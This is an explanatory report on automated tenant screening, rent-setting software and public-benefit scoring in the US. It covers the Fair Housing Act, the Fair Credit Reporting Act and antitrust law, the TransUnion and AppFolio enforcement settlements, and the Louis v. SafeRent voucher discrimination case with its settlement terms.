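# Automated decisions in housing and local services: harms, lawsuits and gaps in the law

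## Three kinds of automated decision and the laws that might cover them

Landlords and public agencies increasingly rely on software for decisions that a leasing agent or caseworker used to make alone. A landlord may follow a program's recommendation on whether to accept an applicant or how much rent to charge, and a city may use software to award benefits, look for fraud or rank people waiting for housing. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment with a housing voucher. These US public subsidies, often called Section 8, pay private landlords much of a low-income tenant's rent. The management company refused her after a screening company gave her a low score, and she and another applicant sued.

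*Rental Housing* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, concluded that federal agencies generally do not monitor such tools directly. The agencies instead enforce older, broader laws on discrimination, credit reports and competition. Someone in Louis's position therefore has to bring a complaint under a statute that Congress wrote before the software existed, and which statute applies depends a good deal on what the software did.

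### What the software does

Tenant screening means checking a rental applicant's credit, eviction and criminal records, usually through a software vendor that returns a report, a score or a recommendation. The landlord or its management firm buys the report, though the applicant often pays for it. *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022), from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), cites a survey in which 68% of renters paid application fees, which typically cover screening. The vendor draws on credit files and court records and sometimes adds proof of income or employment. It rarely includes past rent payments, which the consumer reporting system holds for only about 2% of US renters, by industry estimates. A leasing agent reads the result and accepts or refuses the applicant.

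Most landlords now screen this way, but the exact share is uncertain. Avail (2026), a survey by a company that sells software to landlords, reported that 65.2% of landlords had digitized their screening. In Rental Housing Journal's *Survey*, a write-up of answers from 700 landlords, 88% said they ran screening reports. These surveys probably over-represent landlords who already like software, so the CFPB's vaguer "most" is safer.

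Owners and managers, especially of large buildings, buy revenue management software to recommend or set the rent of each apartment. According to GAO, the inputs may be public or proprietary and include occupancy, market trends and the prices of comparable units. The software forecasts demand and suggests a rent, which a property manager can accept or override. HUD, the federal housing department, uses private data, including data from a rent-setting tool, to calculate fair market rents, which help determine how much rent a voucher can cover.

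Governments run public benefit and fraud-scoring systems. A welfare office, unemployment agency or housing authority builds the model itself or hires a contractor. The model mostly uses information the office already holds: income records, household details, past dealings with the claimant, and sometimes answers to a questionnaire about health or homelessness. The output may be an amount of help (such as weekly hours of home care), a place in a queue, or a risk score that officials use to decide whom to refuse, investigate or serve first. A caseworker or investigator usually handles the next step. Errors do more harm here than in the private market, because someone wrongly flagged for fraud (a false positive) has no other welfare office to turn to, while a refused renter can pay another fee and apply elsewhere.

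In court, the purpose of the software often matters less than how much of the judgment the vendor has built into it. CrimSAFE, a criminal-record product, is close to a pure filter. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Connecticut, said that the landlord chooses which kinds of offense count, how serious they must be and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions. The program then reports which applicants have matching records. The filter still contains some of the vendor's judgment, because the vendor defined the categories, but the landlord can see the rule.

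A scoring product gives the landlord a number based on factors and weights chosen by the vendor. According to GAO, Louis and her co-plaintiff alleged that SafeRent's score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to housing but left out housing vouchers. The CFPB found no independent or public evidence that screening reports reliably predict how a tenant will behave, and little sign that vendors test their models as lenders do. Landlords could in principle correct for this by reading the records behind the score, but they may not do so. *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* (Karpinski, 2025) cites an experiment by Wonyoung So in which landlords assessing simulated reports relied mainly on the score, although the records often held context such as a dismissed eviction case.

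Other software carries out the decision. A pricing program can post a new rent without waiting for a manager, and Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system that found claimants guilty of fraud and began collecting money from them. An AI agent, which uses its own tools and accounts to work through a task in several steps with little human direction, could handle the whole exchange with an applicant. Whether a person makes the final decision affects who is liable. CoreLogic, the vendor of CrimSAFE, escaped liability because the landlord made the final choice, so CoreLogic's link to the refusal was not direct enough to make it the "proximate cause" and hold it legally responsible.

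### The Fair Housing Act

The Fair Housing Act (FHA) of 1968 prohibits discrimination in the sale, rental or financing of housing because of race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. It does not list voucher use, so Louis's federal claim had to allege racial discrimination.

A plaintiff can claim disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as a landlord asking a vendor to mark down applicants from Black neighborhoods because of race, even if the instruction looks technical. Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, and it requires no proof of intent. Most complaints about software claim disparate impact, since a rule such as a credit-score cutoff applies to everyone and a landlord can adopt it without meaning any harm.

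In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, which federal appeals courts had accepted for decades. A Texas nonprofit had challenged how the state allocated tax credits for low-income housing. Between 1999 and 2008, the state approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed non-elderly units in areas less than 10% white, against 37.4% in areas at least 90% white. The Act makes it unlawful to refuse to rent or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, read the quoted phrase as referring to results. He also relied on a 1988 amendment that lets landlords exclude people with certain drug convictions, since this exemption would serve no purpose if the Act covered only intentional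 discrimination. By the same reasoning, landlords who screen out people with other convictions can face a disparate-impact claim. Justice Thomas, in dissent, argued that "because of" ordinarily means "by reason of", so there is no violation without a discriminatory motive.

The majority put several limits on the doctrine. A plaintiff must identify a policy that caused the statistical gap, and a one-time decision might not count as a policy. Landlords and housing authorities must be allowed to explain the valid interest behind a rule, partly because Kennedy feared that they would otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits.

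Courts work through these claims in three steps, which HUD wrote into a regulation in 2013. HUD (2023) reinstated that version after a federal judge blocked a 2020 rewrite that would have made claims harder to bring. Under the regulation, *Discriminatory effect prohibited* (Code of Federal Regulations), the plaintiff must first prove that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. If the defendant does, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect. As of July 2026, HUD had proposed to repeal the regulation (HUD, 2026) but had not done so. According to Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, repeal would leave courts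 to judge such claims without the regulation.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, a landlord accepts every applicant with a vendor's risk score of at least 650 and refuses everyone else. In one year, 500 white and 200 Black people apply. A tenants' lawyer later proposes also accepting applicants below 650 who can show twelve months of on-time rent.

| Rule (invented figures) | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio of Black to white approval rate |
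|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 650 or more | 350 of 500 (70%) | 84 of 200 (42%) | 0.60 |
| Score of 650, or a year of on-time rent | 375 of 500 (75%) | 132 of 200 (66%) | 0.88 |

At the first step, the lawyer points to the ratio of 0.60. HUD's regulation sets no number at which a gap becomes unlawful, but a 1978 federal guideline on hiring treated a ratio below four fifths (0.80) as a sign of adverse impact. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap, since 28 percentage points is almost seven standard errors for groups of this size. Because the cutoff is the only ground for refusal, it must have produced the gap. If the landlord had also required an income of three times the rent, the lawyer would have had to separate the effects of the two rules.

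The landlord then has to justify the cutoff. Its records from before it used the score show that 12% of tenants below 650 missed a payment in their first year, against 5% of those above. This evidence from its own building is much stronger than a vendor's brochure promising fewer evictions, because the regulation requires evidence and rules out a justification that is "hypothetical or speculative". The CFPB found little public evidence for the scores, so a landlord who has never checked one against its own tenants may struggle to justify a cutoff.

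At the third step, the lawyer searches the same records and finds that tenants with low scores but a year of on-time rent missed payments 5% of the time, the same rate as high scorers. A rule that also accepts these tenants protects the landlord's income equally well and admits 48 more Black applicants and 25 more white ones. The landlord loses because the alternative only has to be less discriminatory, even if some gap remains. If those tenants had missed payments 11% of the time, the lawyer would have no alternative that served the landlord's interest, and the original cutoff would probably survive despite its ratio of 0.60.

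### Who can bring a fair housing case

Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement by private persons*, a person who has suffered discrimination may sue in federal or state court within two years. The person can instead complain to HUD, which investigates and tries to broker a settlement. If HUD issues a formal charge, either side can move the case to federal court, where the Justice Department takes it up. The Justice Department can also sue on its own over a pattern of discrimination. States mostly enforce their own fair housing laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing and elsewhere, according to NFHA (2026), a release from the National Fair Housing Alliance, a coalition of civil rights groups.

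Private nonprofits process the great majority of fair housing complaints. NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) counts 20,805 complaints handled by these groups and the Justice Department together in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. NFHA attributes the decline to cuts in the groups' funding, not to a drop in discrimination. The groups have also lost some of their power to sue in their own name. In the CrimSAFE case, the Second Circuit held that a Connecticut fair housing group could not become a plaintiff simply by spending money to investigate and oppose the product. This limit matters especially in cases about software, because a single rejected applicant rarely has the data to show a pattern.

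### Credit reports, competition and due process

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs consumer reports, including tenant screening reports. Screening companies must follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. A landlord who refuses someone, or offers worse terms, partly because of a report must send an adverse action notice that names the company that produced the report and explains the right to dispute errors. The CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and states can enforce the Act. Consumers can also sue, though most courts have held that they cannot sue a landlord over a missing notice. The FCRA does not address reports that are accurate but unfair, so it offers little help with Louis's main complaint, which was about how the score weighed her record.

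The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. That last protection could help voucher holders, but the Act covers only credit. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Chicago held in *Laramore v. Ritchie Realty* that an ordinary apartment lease is not a credit transaction, so the Act applies mainly to mortgages and to loans that help tenants pay deposits or rent. Rejected borrowers, federal regulators and the Justice Department can sue under the Act, while the states' role is less settled.

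Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, especially price fixing. A violation does not depend on protected traits. Landlords who independently decide to raise rents do not violate it, even if they do so in the same week. The dispute over revenue management software is whether landlords in effect agree on prices when they give one vendor nonpublic data, such as the rents in signed leases and renewal offers, and then follow its recommendations. The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of residents. Tenants who overpaid can sue for three times their loss, which makes this the most lucrative of these laws for private lawyers.

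Due process, the constitutional requirement of notice and a fair chance to object before the government takes away a protected benefit, binds public bodies but generally not private landlords. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) courts have weighed what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk against the government's interest. Officials who cannot explain why a program cut someone's benefit have a weak case under that test, as happened in Arkansas after the state automated decisions about home-care hours. People already receiving a benefit have the strongest claim, and someone still on a waiting list may have none. Claimants bring these suits, often through legal-aid lawyers, and usually name the responsible officials because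 states are largely immune from damages. A welfare claimant in Rotterdam has to rely on Dutch and European law instead.

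## Errors in tenant background reports and the Fair Credit Reporting Act

A tenant screening report carries one company's name, but that company has usually bought much of the contents from other firms. The fullest public account of how this works comes from a lawsuit that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair business practices, and the CFPB filed in October 2023 against the credit bureau TransUnion and its subsidiary TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), the subsidiary sold reports to thousands of landlords, managers, employers and other screening companies, and hundreds of thousands of those reports each year contained eviction records.

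### From the courthouse to the report

TransUnion supplied the credit information itself. Criminal records came from courts, court-run databases and outside vendors. The subsidiary bought its eviction records from the data company LexisNexis. Under their contract, the subsidiary accepted the records "AS IS" and agreed not to rely on LexisNexis for their accuracy or completeness. LexisNexis promised only reasonable efforts, and the subsidiary set no specific accuracy requirements for it.

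One eviction case can produce several court entries over months or years. The landlord files a claim, and the court may then dismiss it, order the tenant to leave or award money. The court may later record that the tenant has paid, and it may seal the whole file. A vendor that copies the file on the first day has only the landlord's accusation and must check again to learn how the case ended.

The screening company also has to decide whether a record belongs to the applicant. Eviction filings usually give a name and the rented address but seldom a date of birth, so the software often has little to compare. Criminal records have more detail, but loose matching rules can still attach them to the wrong person. In 2018, RealPage settled an FTC case over a program that compared housing applications with criminal records, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Settles Fair Credit Reporting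 Act Action Tenant Background Screening Company*. The FTC alleged that the program could match a record to an applicant using an exact surname plus an approximate first name or date of birth.

A hypothetical case shows how an outdated record matched to the wrong person can lead to a refusal. In March 2023 a landlord sues a tenant named Daniel Ortiz for $2,400 in unpaid rent. The tenant proves that he paid, and the court dismisses the case in April. A data vendor copied the record in March and never updated it, so its copy doesn't show the dismissal. Two years later, a different Daniel Ortiz applies for an apartment across the state. The screening program searches the state's eviction records for his name and treats the 2023 filing as his. The program requires only a matching name, although it could also have compared the address in the filing with the addresses in his credit file.

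Ortiz's report now shows an eviction filing, no outcome and a figure of $2,400. The landlord has asked the screening company to recommend refusal for anyone with an eviction record in the past five years, so the report comes back marked "decline". The leasing agent turns him down that afternoon and offers the apartment to the next person. Stricter matching would have removed the record. Updating the outcome might not have helped, because the landlord's rule counts even dismissed cases.

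### The case against TransUnion

The TransUnion complaint was mostly about how the company handled eviction records after matching them. Until April 2021, the subsidiary listed each court entry separately and mixed entries from different cases. A renter with two cases, each with a filing and a ruling, could appear to have four cases. The company began grouping the entries only after the FTC sent it a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena, and it kept sending the old layout to some customers.

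Some reports left out dismissals that courts had entered months or years earlier, or showed judgments for the landlord in dismissed cases. Until at least early 2019, a field labeled "Judgment Amount" often showed the amount the landlord had claimed, even if the tenant had won. Sealed cases also stayed in the reports. The updates from LexisNexis may have missed changes to cases that were more than a year old and had only the original filing on record, and the agencies alleged that the subsidiary knew of this gap by June 2018.

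TransUnion neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. But several concern things the company could hardly dispute, such as the layout of its reports and the wording of its contract. The subsidiary also received tens of thousands of disputes about eviction records. That number is small compared with the number of reports it sold, but renters can't dispute reports they never see.

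On October 18, 2023, the court entered the settlement, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2023). It required TransUnion to set aside $11 million for renters and pay a $4 million penalty, the largest total the FTC had obtained in a tenant screening case. Renters qualified for money if their disputes had led TransUnion to change an eviction outcome, a judgment amount or a sealed record. They also qualified if TransUnion had recommended refusing them because of an eviction record and their records included a case with no final outcome. Renters who lost an apartment over a duplicated entry and never disputed it did not qualify.

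The order also requires TransUnion to have procedures to keep sealed records, cases without a final outcome and duplicate entries for the same case out of its reports. The only sums the reports may show are final judgments and payments toward them. TransUnion must look for patterns in disputes and trace their causes. It must also offer landlords a template refusal letter that prompts them to attach the report and give their main reasons, although landlords do not have to use it.

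In 2020 AppFolio, a California company that sells background reports to property managers, agreed to pay $4.25 million to settle FTC allegations that, until at least April 2019, it had passed on a vendor's criminal and eviction records without taking reasonable steps to check them. The FTC alleged that some reports contained records of people whose names or birth dates didn't match the applicant's, and that others listed the same case more than once. AppFolio (2020) admitted no wrongdoing and said its matching and filtering were designed for maximum possible accuracy.

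None of the money from AppFolio's settlement went to renters. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, dissented for that reason, according to *FTC Settlement Over Tenant Screening Algorithm Lacks Safeguards, Redress for Victims* (2020), a note by the US privacy group EPIC. Chopra (2020) also called AppFolio's violations significantly worse than RealPage's. By 2023 he was director of the CFPB, and the TransUnion settlement included the compensation for renters that he had wanted from AppFolio.

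These cases cannot show how common errors are across the industry. In November 2022, the CFPB published its market report and *Consumer Snapshot* (2022), a study of renters' experiences. The bureau analyzed more than 24,000 complaints and held focus groups with 44 renters, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *CFPB Releases Joint Reports on Problems in Tenant Background Screenings* (2022). It found that wrong, outdated and incomplete records raised renters' costs and made good housing harder to find. It also reported that many landlords did not consistently tell applicants about their right to dispute a report.

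Renters sent in roughly 26,700 complaints between January 2019 and September 2022, but these cannot give an error rate because people complain when something has gone wrong. The market report used public information from a sample of 17 companies, according to Orrick's *CFPB highlights tenant background check problems* (2022). *CFPB Highlights Purported Problems With Tenant Background Checks* (2022), on the law firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, objected that this information was mostly marketing material, lawsuits and past enforcement actions. The studies are good evidence of the kinds of error that occur, but weak evidence of how often they occur.

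### What a rejected applicant can do

The FCRA requires only that companies use reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, so a company can make a mistake without breaking the law if its procedures were reasonable. The Act also generally bars reports from including eviction cases, arrests and most other negative items more than seven years old. It sets no such limit for criminal convictions, so a CrimSAFE customer can look back 99 years.

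After Ortiz receives the landlord's adverse action notice, he has 60 days to request a free copy of his file, which must include the sources of the information. Renters need to know the sources because an error corrected only in the screening company's copy may still appear in another company's report. Until June 2021, TransUnion's subsidiary did not tell renters that LexisNexis was one of its sources. Carmen Arroyo, a plaintiff in the CrimSAFE litigation, brought a separate claim over access to a file.

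Ortiz can then dispute the record for free. The company generally has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if he sends more information during that time, and must delete anything it cannot verify. If he asks, it must also tell any landlord who received the report in the past six months that it has deleted the item.

By then the apartment is probably gone. The Act does not require the landlord to hold it during a dispute, or to reconsider Ortiz once the company has corrected his record. *Tenant Screening Report Errors* (Credit Plainly, 2026), a consumer guide, advises renters to keep looking for housing while a dispute runs. Job applicants have more protection, because an employer must notify them before rejecting them over a background report, which gives them a chance to point out a mistake in time (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update*, 2026). A similar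 rule for landlords would delay some lettings by a few days, but it would have given Ortiz a chance to show that the record belonged to someone else.

The rules on scores are even weaker. A landlord who refuses someone because of an ordinary credit score must disclose the score, its possible range and the main factors that lowered it. However, the Act defines a credit score as one used by a person who makes or arranges a loan. Read literally, that leaves out a score built to predict missed rent or eviction. Renters have a right to see their files, but the Act expressly allows reporting companies to leave risk scores out of them. A renter may therefore learn which company produced a score without learning the score or how the company calculated it.

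The TransUnion order seems to go further because it requires the file to include everything the subsidiary might give a landlord. On its face, that covers a score or recommendation, but the order binds only TransUnion. When it announced the case, the CFPB (2023) warned that a score or recommendation can hide false information from both the landlord and the renter.

A correct record can also mislead. A tenant who withheld rent over a broken boiler and won in court still has an eviction filing on record, and a screening company can report it for seven years if the report includes the outcome. The Act does not require evidence that such a filing predicts anything about the next tenancy.

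### The industry's case

Landlords have reason to screen tenants, since one who picks badly may lose months of rent before a court returns the apartment, and a small owner may still have a mortgage to pay. Fixed criteria applied to written records also leave a leasing agent less room for prejudice than a conversation does. If screening companies accepted only records with a matching date of birth, they would exclude most genuine evictions along with the false matches.

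Vendors also argue that their scores rest on rental data. According to *CFPB and FTC Take Action Against TransUnion Under the FCRA*, a page by Consumer Attorneys, a law firm that represents renters, TransUnion built its ResidentScore on 500,000 resident records to predict a successful tenancy. The score runs from 350 to 850. Rental records are a more relevant basis than a general credit score, but the argument would be much more persuasive if the company published how often its predictions were correct.

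The industry's strongest complaint may be that the law is vague. Lawyers noted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC settles claims alleging tenant background screening company failed to use reasonable* (2020) that tenant screening, unlike credit reporting, has no standards for what companies must search, update and report. Companies have had to work out what counts as "reasonable procedures" partly from other companies' settlements.

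### Enforcement since 2025

For a few years the CFPB offered guidance. In a 2021 advisory opinion, it explained that matching records by name alone was not a reasonable procedure. In January 2024 it issued two more opinions, one on duplicate, sealed and incomplete records, which addressed many of the same problems as the TransUnion complaint, and one on what companies must disclose from a renter's file. *Regulatory Reversal*, by Hudson Cook, a law firm that advises the industry, credits these documents with shaping how screening companies complied.

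On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew all three, along with a 2021 bulletin on the reporting of rental information. In its notice, the bureau argued that guidance should exist only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies (Federal Register, 2025). It also announced that it would limit its enforcement to what the law strictly requires, since the FTC, the Justice Department and the states could act instead. Kuehn and colleagues point out that the withdrawals did not include one relevant opinion, on obviously false data.

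The withdrawal did not change the statute, so a judge can still find that name-only matching violates it. But renters have lost an official interpretation to cite, and companies have lost a fairly clear list of what to fix, even though the policy was meant to make compliance easier. The CFPB went further in October 2025 with *Fair Credit Reporting Act Preemption of State Laws* (2025), a rule stating its view that the FCRA generally overrides state laws on broad areas of credit reporting. Courts will decide whether that view is correct, but a screening company can now cite the rule when it challenges a stricter state law.

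The CFPB has done very little enforcement of any kind since then. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 1, 2026), the bureau has started one new enforcement case under its new priorities, compared with between 8 and 56 a year in the past. It also dropped 57% of its existing cases, and its staff fell by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026. Kroll (2026) reported in *The Trump Administration’s Plan for Protecting Consumers?* that the one new case ended in a $1 penalty.

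TransUnion's screening order appears to still be in effect. As of June 2026, the CFPB's case page, *TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions, Inc. and Trans Union LLC*, listed no termination. The bureau ended a different TransUnion order three years early in November 2025, but that one concerned security freezes on credit files, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB makes early exit from consent order against TransUnion*. The bureau could cancel the freeze order because it had issued that order itself, but a federal judge entered the screening order and kept control of it.

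The FTC still brings rental cases. In November 2026, it and four states accused Progress Residential, the largest US manager of single-family rental homes, of hiding fees from renters (FTC, 2026). The company agreed to pay $49.8 million (*Private Equity-Owned Landlord Paying $49.8 Million Over Hidden Fees*, Claims Journal, 2026). The case did not involve background reports, so it is weak evidence that the FTC would bring another case like the one against TransUnion.

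Renters can still sue screening companies, and private class actions against TransUnion's subsidiary raised many of the same faults as the agencies did, according to the legal blog network LexBlog. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for willful violations, without proof of financial loss. But renters can't sue over a report they don't know about, and they usually learn of one from the landlord's notice. Because most courts do not let renters sue over a missing notice, a landlord who never sends one faces little legal risk unless a government agency acts.

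## The SafeRent Score and applicants with housing vouchers

In her lawsuit, Mary Louis objected to a landlord refusing her over her weak credit history when a housing authority would have paid most of her rent. Her case did not depend on a mistake in her record.

In May 2021 she applied for an apartment at Granada Highlands in Malden, near Boston. Her voucher covered about 69% of her rent. Metropolitan Management Group, which ran the complex, emailed her that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. The Associated Press story *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (Bedayn, 2024) reports that she had already given notice on her old apartment and had a granddaughter to look after. She sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. Metropolitan replied, "We do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome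 of the Tenant Screening." Her son eventually found her an apartment on Facebook Marketplace. It cost $200 a month more than the one she had lost and was in a high-crime area.

A different landlord similarly refused Monica Douglas, another Black woman with a voucher. Her score counted an eviction and debts unrelated to rent. By her account, the eviction came after an earlier landlord wanted her unit for a relative and she couldn't move out fast enough. Douglas appealed the refusal with the help of a housing advocacy group, and the new landlord accepted her. So at least one SafeRent customer could overrule the score, which suggests that Metropolitan's "cannot" described its own policy.

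In May 2022, Louis, Douglas and Community Action Agency of Somerville, a nonprofit that helps voucher holders find homes, sued SafeRent Solutions. Louis also sued Metropolitan.

### What went into the score

SafeRent is the new name of CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, the vendor of CrimSAFE. The SafeRent Score, a separate product, rates applicants from 200 to 800. According to the plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2022), the formula draws on credit bureau data and scores, bankruptcies, past-due accounts, payment performance and eviction history. SafeRent did not disclose how much each factor counted.

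The landlord chooses the cutoff in consultation with SafeRent but cannot change the formula. For example, a landlord might accept everyone with at least 500, accept people between 450 and 499 on conditions (usually a larger deposit) and refuse the rest. SafeRent then sends the landlord the score and a recommendation to approve or decline, but not the credit details behind them. One property's representative told a legal-aid office that staff passed on the applicant's information and waited for a passing score. The representative added, "We really don't need to know anything else".

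The plaintiffs had two objections to the formula. First, it relied on evidence about the wrong kind of debt. Credit scores predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind on a loan, but a person can fall behind on a credit card while paying the rent every month, as Louis apparently had. Second, it ignored the voucher. In 2021 housing authorities paid Massachusetts landlords an average of $1,159 a month for each voucher holder, while tenants spent $423 on rent and utilities. The authority therefore covered at least 73% of the rent. If a tenant loses a job, the authority's share goes up, so a job loss is much less risky for the landlord than it would be with other tenants.

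A tenant with a voucher may still damage the apartment or miss their share of the rent. SafeRent told landlords that people with high scores also took care of the property and stayed longer, which a voucher does not guarantee. But it is not obvious why an old credit card debt would predict those things.

### The disparate-impact argument

The plaintiffs challenged the practice of scoring voucher holders with a formula that leaned on credit history. To show that it hurt Black and Hispanic applicants more, they used figures on consumers in general, which Judge Angel Kelley summarized in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023):

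| Consumers, October 2021 | Median credit score | Share with subprime scores |
|---|---|---|
| White | 725 | 18.3% |
| Hispanic | 661 | 31.5% |
| Black | 612 | 45.1% |

The plaintiffs traced these gaps to a long history of unequal wealth. In 2017, Black families owned less than seven cents for every dollar that white families owned. The plaintiffs also cited figures showing that voucher holders were more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

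If a poor credit record lowers the SafeRent Score, and a low score leads to refusal, a group with worse credit will face more refusals. Other inputs, such as bankruptcies and past-due accounts, probably have the same effect. Eviction history is the only input not directly about money, and many evictions start with unpaid rent.

The plaintiffs argued that no business need could justify the effect, because the voucher already protected the landlord's income. Even if a court had disagreed, Louis's 16 years of rent payments suggest a less discriminatory alternative, such as considering an applicant's record of paying rent.

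The comparison was the weak point in the plaintiffs' case. SafeRent and Metropolitan objected that the plaintiffs had no figures on actual refusals and needed to compare Black and Hispanic voucher holders with other voucher holders. Everyone with a voucher has a low income, and people with low incomes tend to have worse credit whatever their race, so the racial gap among voucher holders may be much smaller than the gap between 612 and 725. The parties settled before discovery, the stage at which they would have exchanged evidence, so no expert tested this on SafeRent's own scores. Testing would have been hard because SafeRent kept no data on applicants' race or vouchers.

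### Source-of-income discrimination

Massachusetts law gave the plaintiffs a way around part of this problem. Unlike the FHA, the state's housing discrimination law prohibits source-of-income discrimination, which means treating a tenant worse because of where the rent money comes from, such as a voucher.

The most obvious violation is an advertisement that turns away voucher holders, but the plaintiffs claimed that a landlord could accept vouchers and still exclude the people who used them by applying a score that ignored the subsidy. In *Burbank Apartments Tenant Association v. Kargman* (2016), the state's highest court had accepted that tenants could bring disparate-impact claims under Massachusetts housing discrimination law, although it rejected the claim in that case as speculative. For this part of the SafeRent case, the plaintiffs had to show that voucher holders fared worse than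 other applicants. They did not need to compare racial groups, so white voucher holders could also benefit. In a state without a law protecting voucher holders, a white applicant with Louis's record would have had no equivalent claim.

### The July 2023 ruling

SafeRent and Metropolitan asked Kelley to dismiss the case. At this stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation.

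| Claim | Against SafeRent | Against Metropolitan (Louis only) |
|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin discrimination, FHA | Survived | Survived |
| Race discrimination, Massachusetts law | Survived | Survived |
| Source-of-income discrimination, Massachusetts law | Survived | Survived |
| Unfair business practices, Massachusetts law | Dismissed | Not brought |

SafeRent's main defense was that it was not a landlord and made no housing decisions. Kelley rejected this, first because the FHA forbids certain acts without limiting who can commit them. Second, SafeRent alone allegedly controlled how applicants scored, landlords allegedly could not see or alter the formula, and Metropolitan had allegedly told Louis that it could not override the result. On those facts, Kelley wrote, SafeRent effectively controlled the decision. Kelley also cited an earlier ruling's warning that a landlord could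 otherwise escape the FHA by having an intermediary discriminate on its behalf.

The route to liability was simpler under Massachusetts law, which also forbids aiding or abetting housing discrimination. Days earlier, a Connecticut judge had ruled that the same company did not itself deny housing through CrimSAFE, but Kelley pointed out that this decision followed a trial and concerned a different product.

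The federal government had argued for much the same reading of the FHA. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2023), which HUD joined, pointed out that courts had long applied the Act to lenders, insurers and appraisers as well as landlords. It took no position on whether SafeRent had discriminated.

SafeRent and Metropolitan had cited a HUD handbook for subsidized apartment buildings, which allows landlords to consider credit history, to argue that HUD approved of credit checks. The government replied that this handbook covered a different program. HUD's guidebook for vouchers mentions factors such as paying rent and caring for the home, but not credit scores or debts unrelated to rent. Kelley left the dispute over HUD's guidance for a later stage, which the case never reached.

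Kelley found the inference from credit scores to refusals plausible enough for the case to proceed. It did not matter that SafeRent had not caused the racial gap in credit, because it had chosen to rely on credit data. Kelley also did not expect the plaintiffs to know how much each factor counted, since SafeRent kept that secret. This last point could help other renters, because a vendor that hides its formula cannot easily demand that they explain it in their first court filing.

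Kelley dismissed only the claim under Massachusetts consumer protection law, which generally requires egregious conduct before a practice counts as unfair. The judge found nothing in the complaint to suggest that SafeRent had acted unscrupulously.

### What SafeRent agreed to

A retired judge mediated in November 2023, and the two sides agreed on terms the following month. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) made the settlement final on November 20, 2024. It covers people who used vouchers and could not rent in Massachusetts because of their SafeRent Score. The covered period began in May 2020 for Black and Hispanic applicants and in May 2021 for others, and ran until April 2024.

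SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2,275,000, with $1,175,000 going to a fund for these renters and up to $1,100,000 to their lawyers. The court awarded the lawyers the full amount, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. SafeRent had records of more than 18,000 Massachusetts applications that fell below a landlord's cutoff. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (2024) cites SafeRent's estimate that 3,300 to 4,200 people qualified.

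The fund also had to cover $10,000 each for Louis and Douglas and an estimated $110,000 to $135,000 in administrative costs. If everyone eligible had claimed, the average payment would have been roughly $240 to $320, less than two months of the extra rent Louis was paying. People who claimed probably received more, because only claimants shared the fund.

The settlement's limits on scoring matter more than the money. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) required them to start within twelve months of the signing and last five years, so they should end by spring 2030. SafeRent sells an "affordable" version of its score, which many landlords use for voucher holders, as well as "market" and "no-credit" versions. Reports from the affordable model can no longer include a score or a recommendation based on one. Reports from the other two can include them only if the landlord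 certifies that the applicant has no voucher. Otherwise, SafeRent provides only the underlying records.

SafeRent may score voucher holders again only if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organization acceptable to both sides, finds the new score valid for them. Scores from other companies need similar validation. This reverses the usual order, in which landlords use a score until someone proves it unfair. But the clause sets no standard for accuracy and leaves open whether a large racial gap would disqualify a score, so much depends on the organization that does the checking.

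SafeRent may still give landlords an ordinary credit score, such as FICO, for a voucher holder if it names the source. A landlord can therefore still refuse someone like Louis over the credit data she complained about, but it would have to set its own rule and could not attribute the refusal to a SafeRent recommendation.

It is not entirely clear whether the limits apply outside Massachusetts. The clauses on scoring do not mention any state, but the plaintiffs' lawyers described the benefit as going to voucher holders there. Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, called the terms a baseline for screening companies nationwide, but other vendors have no duty to follow them.

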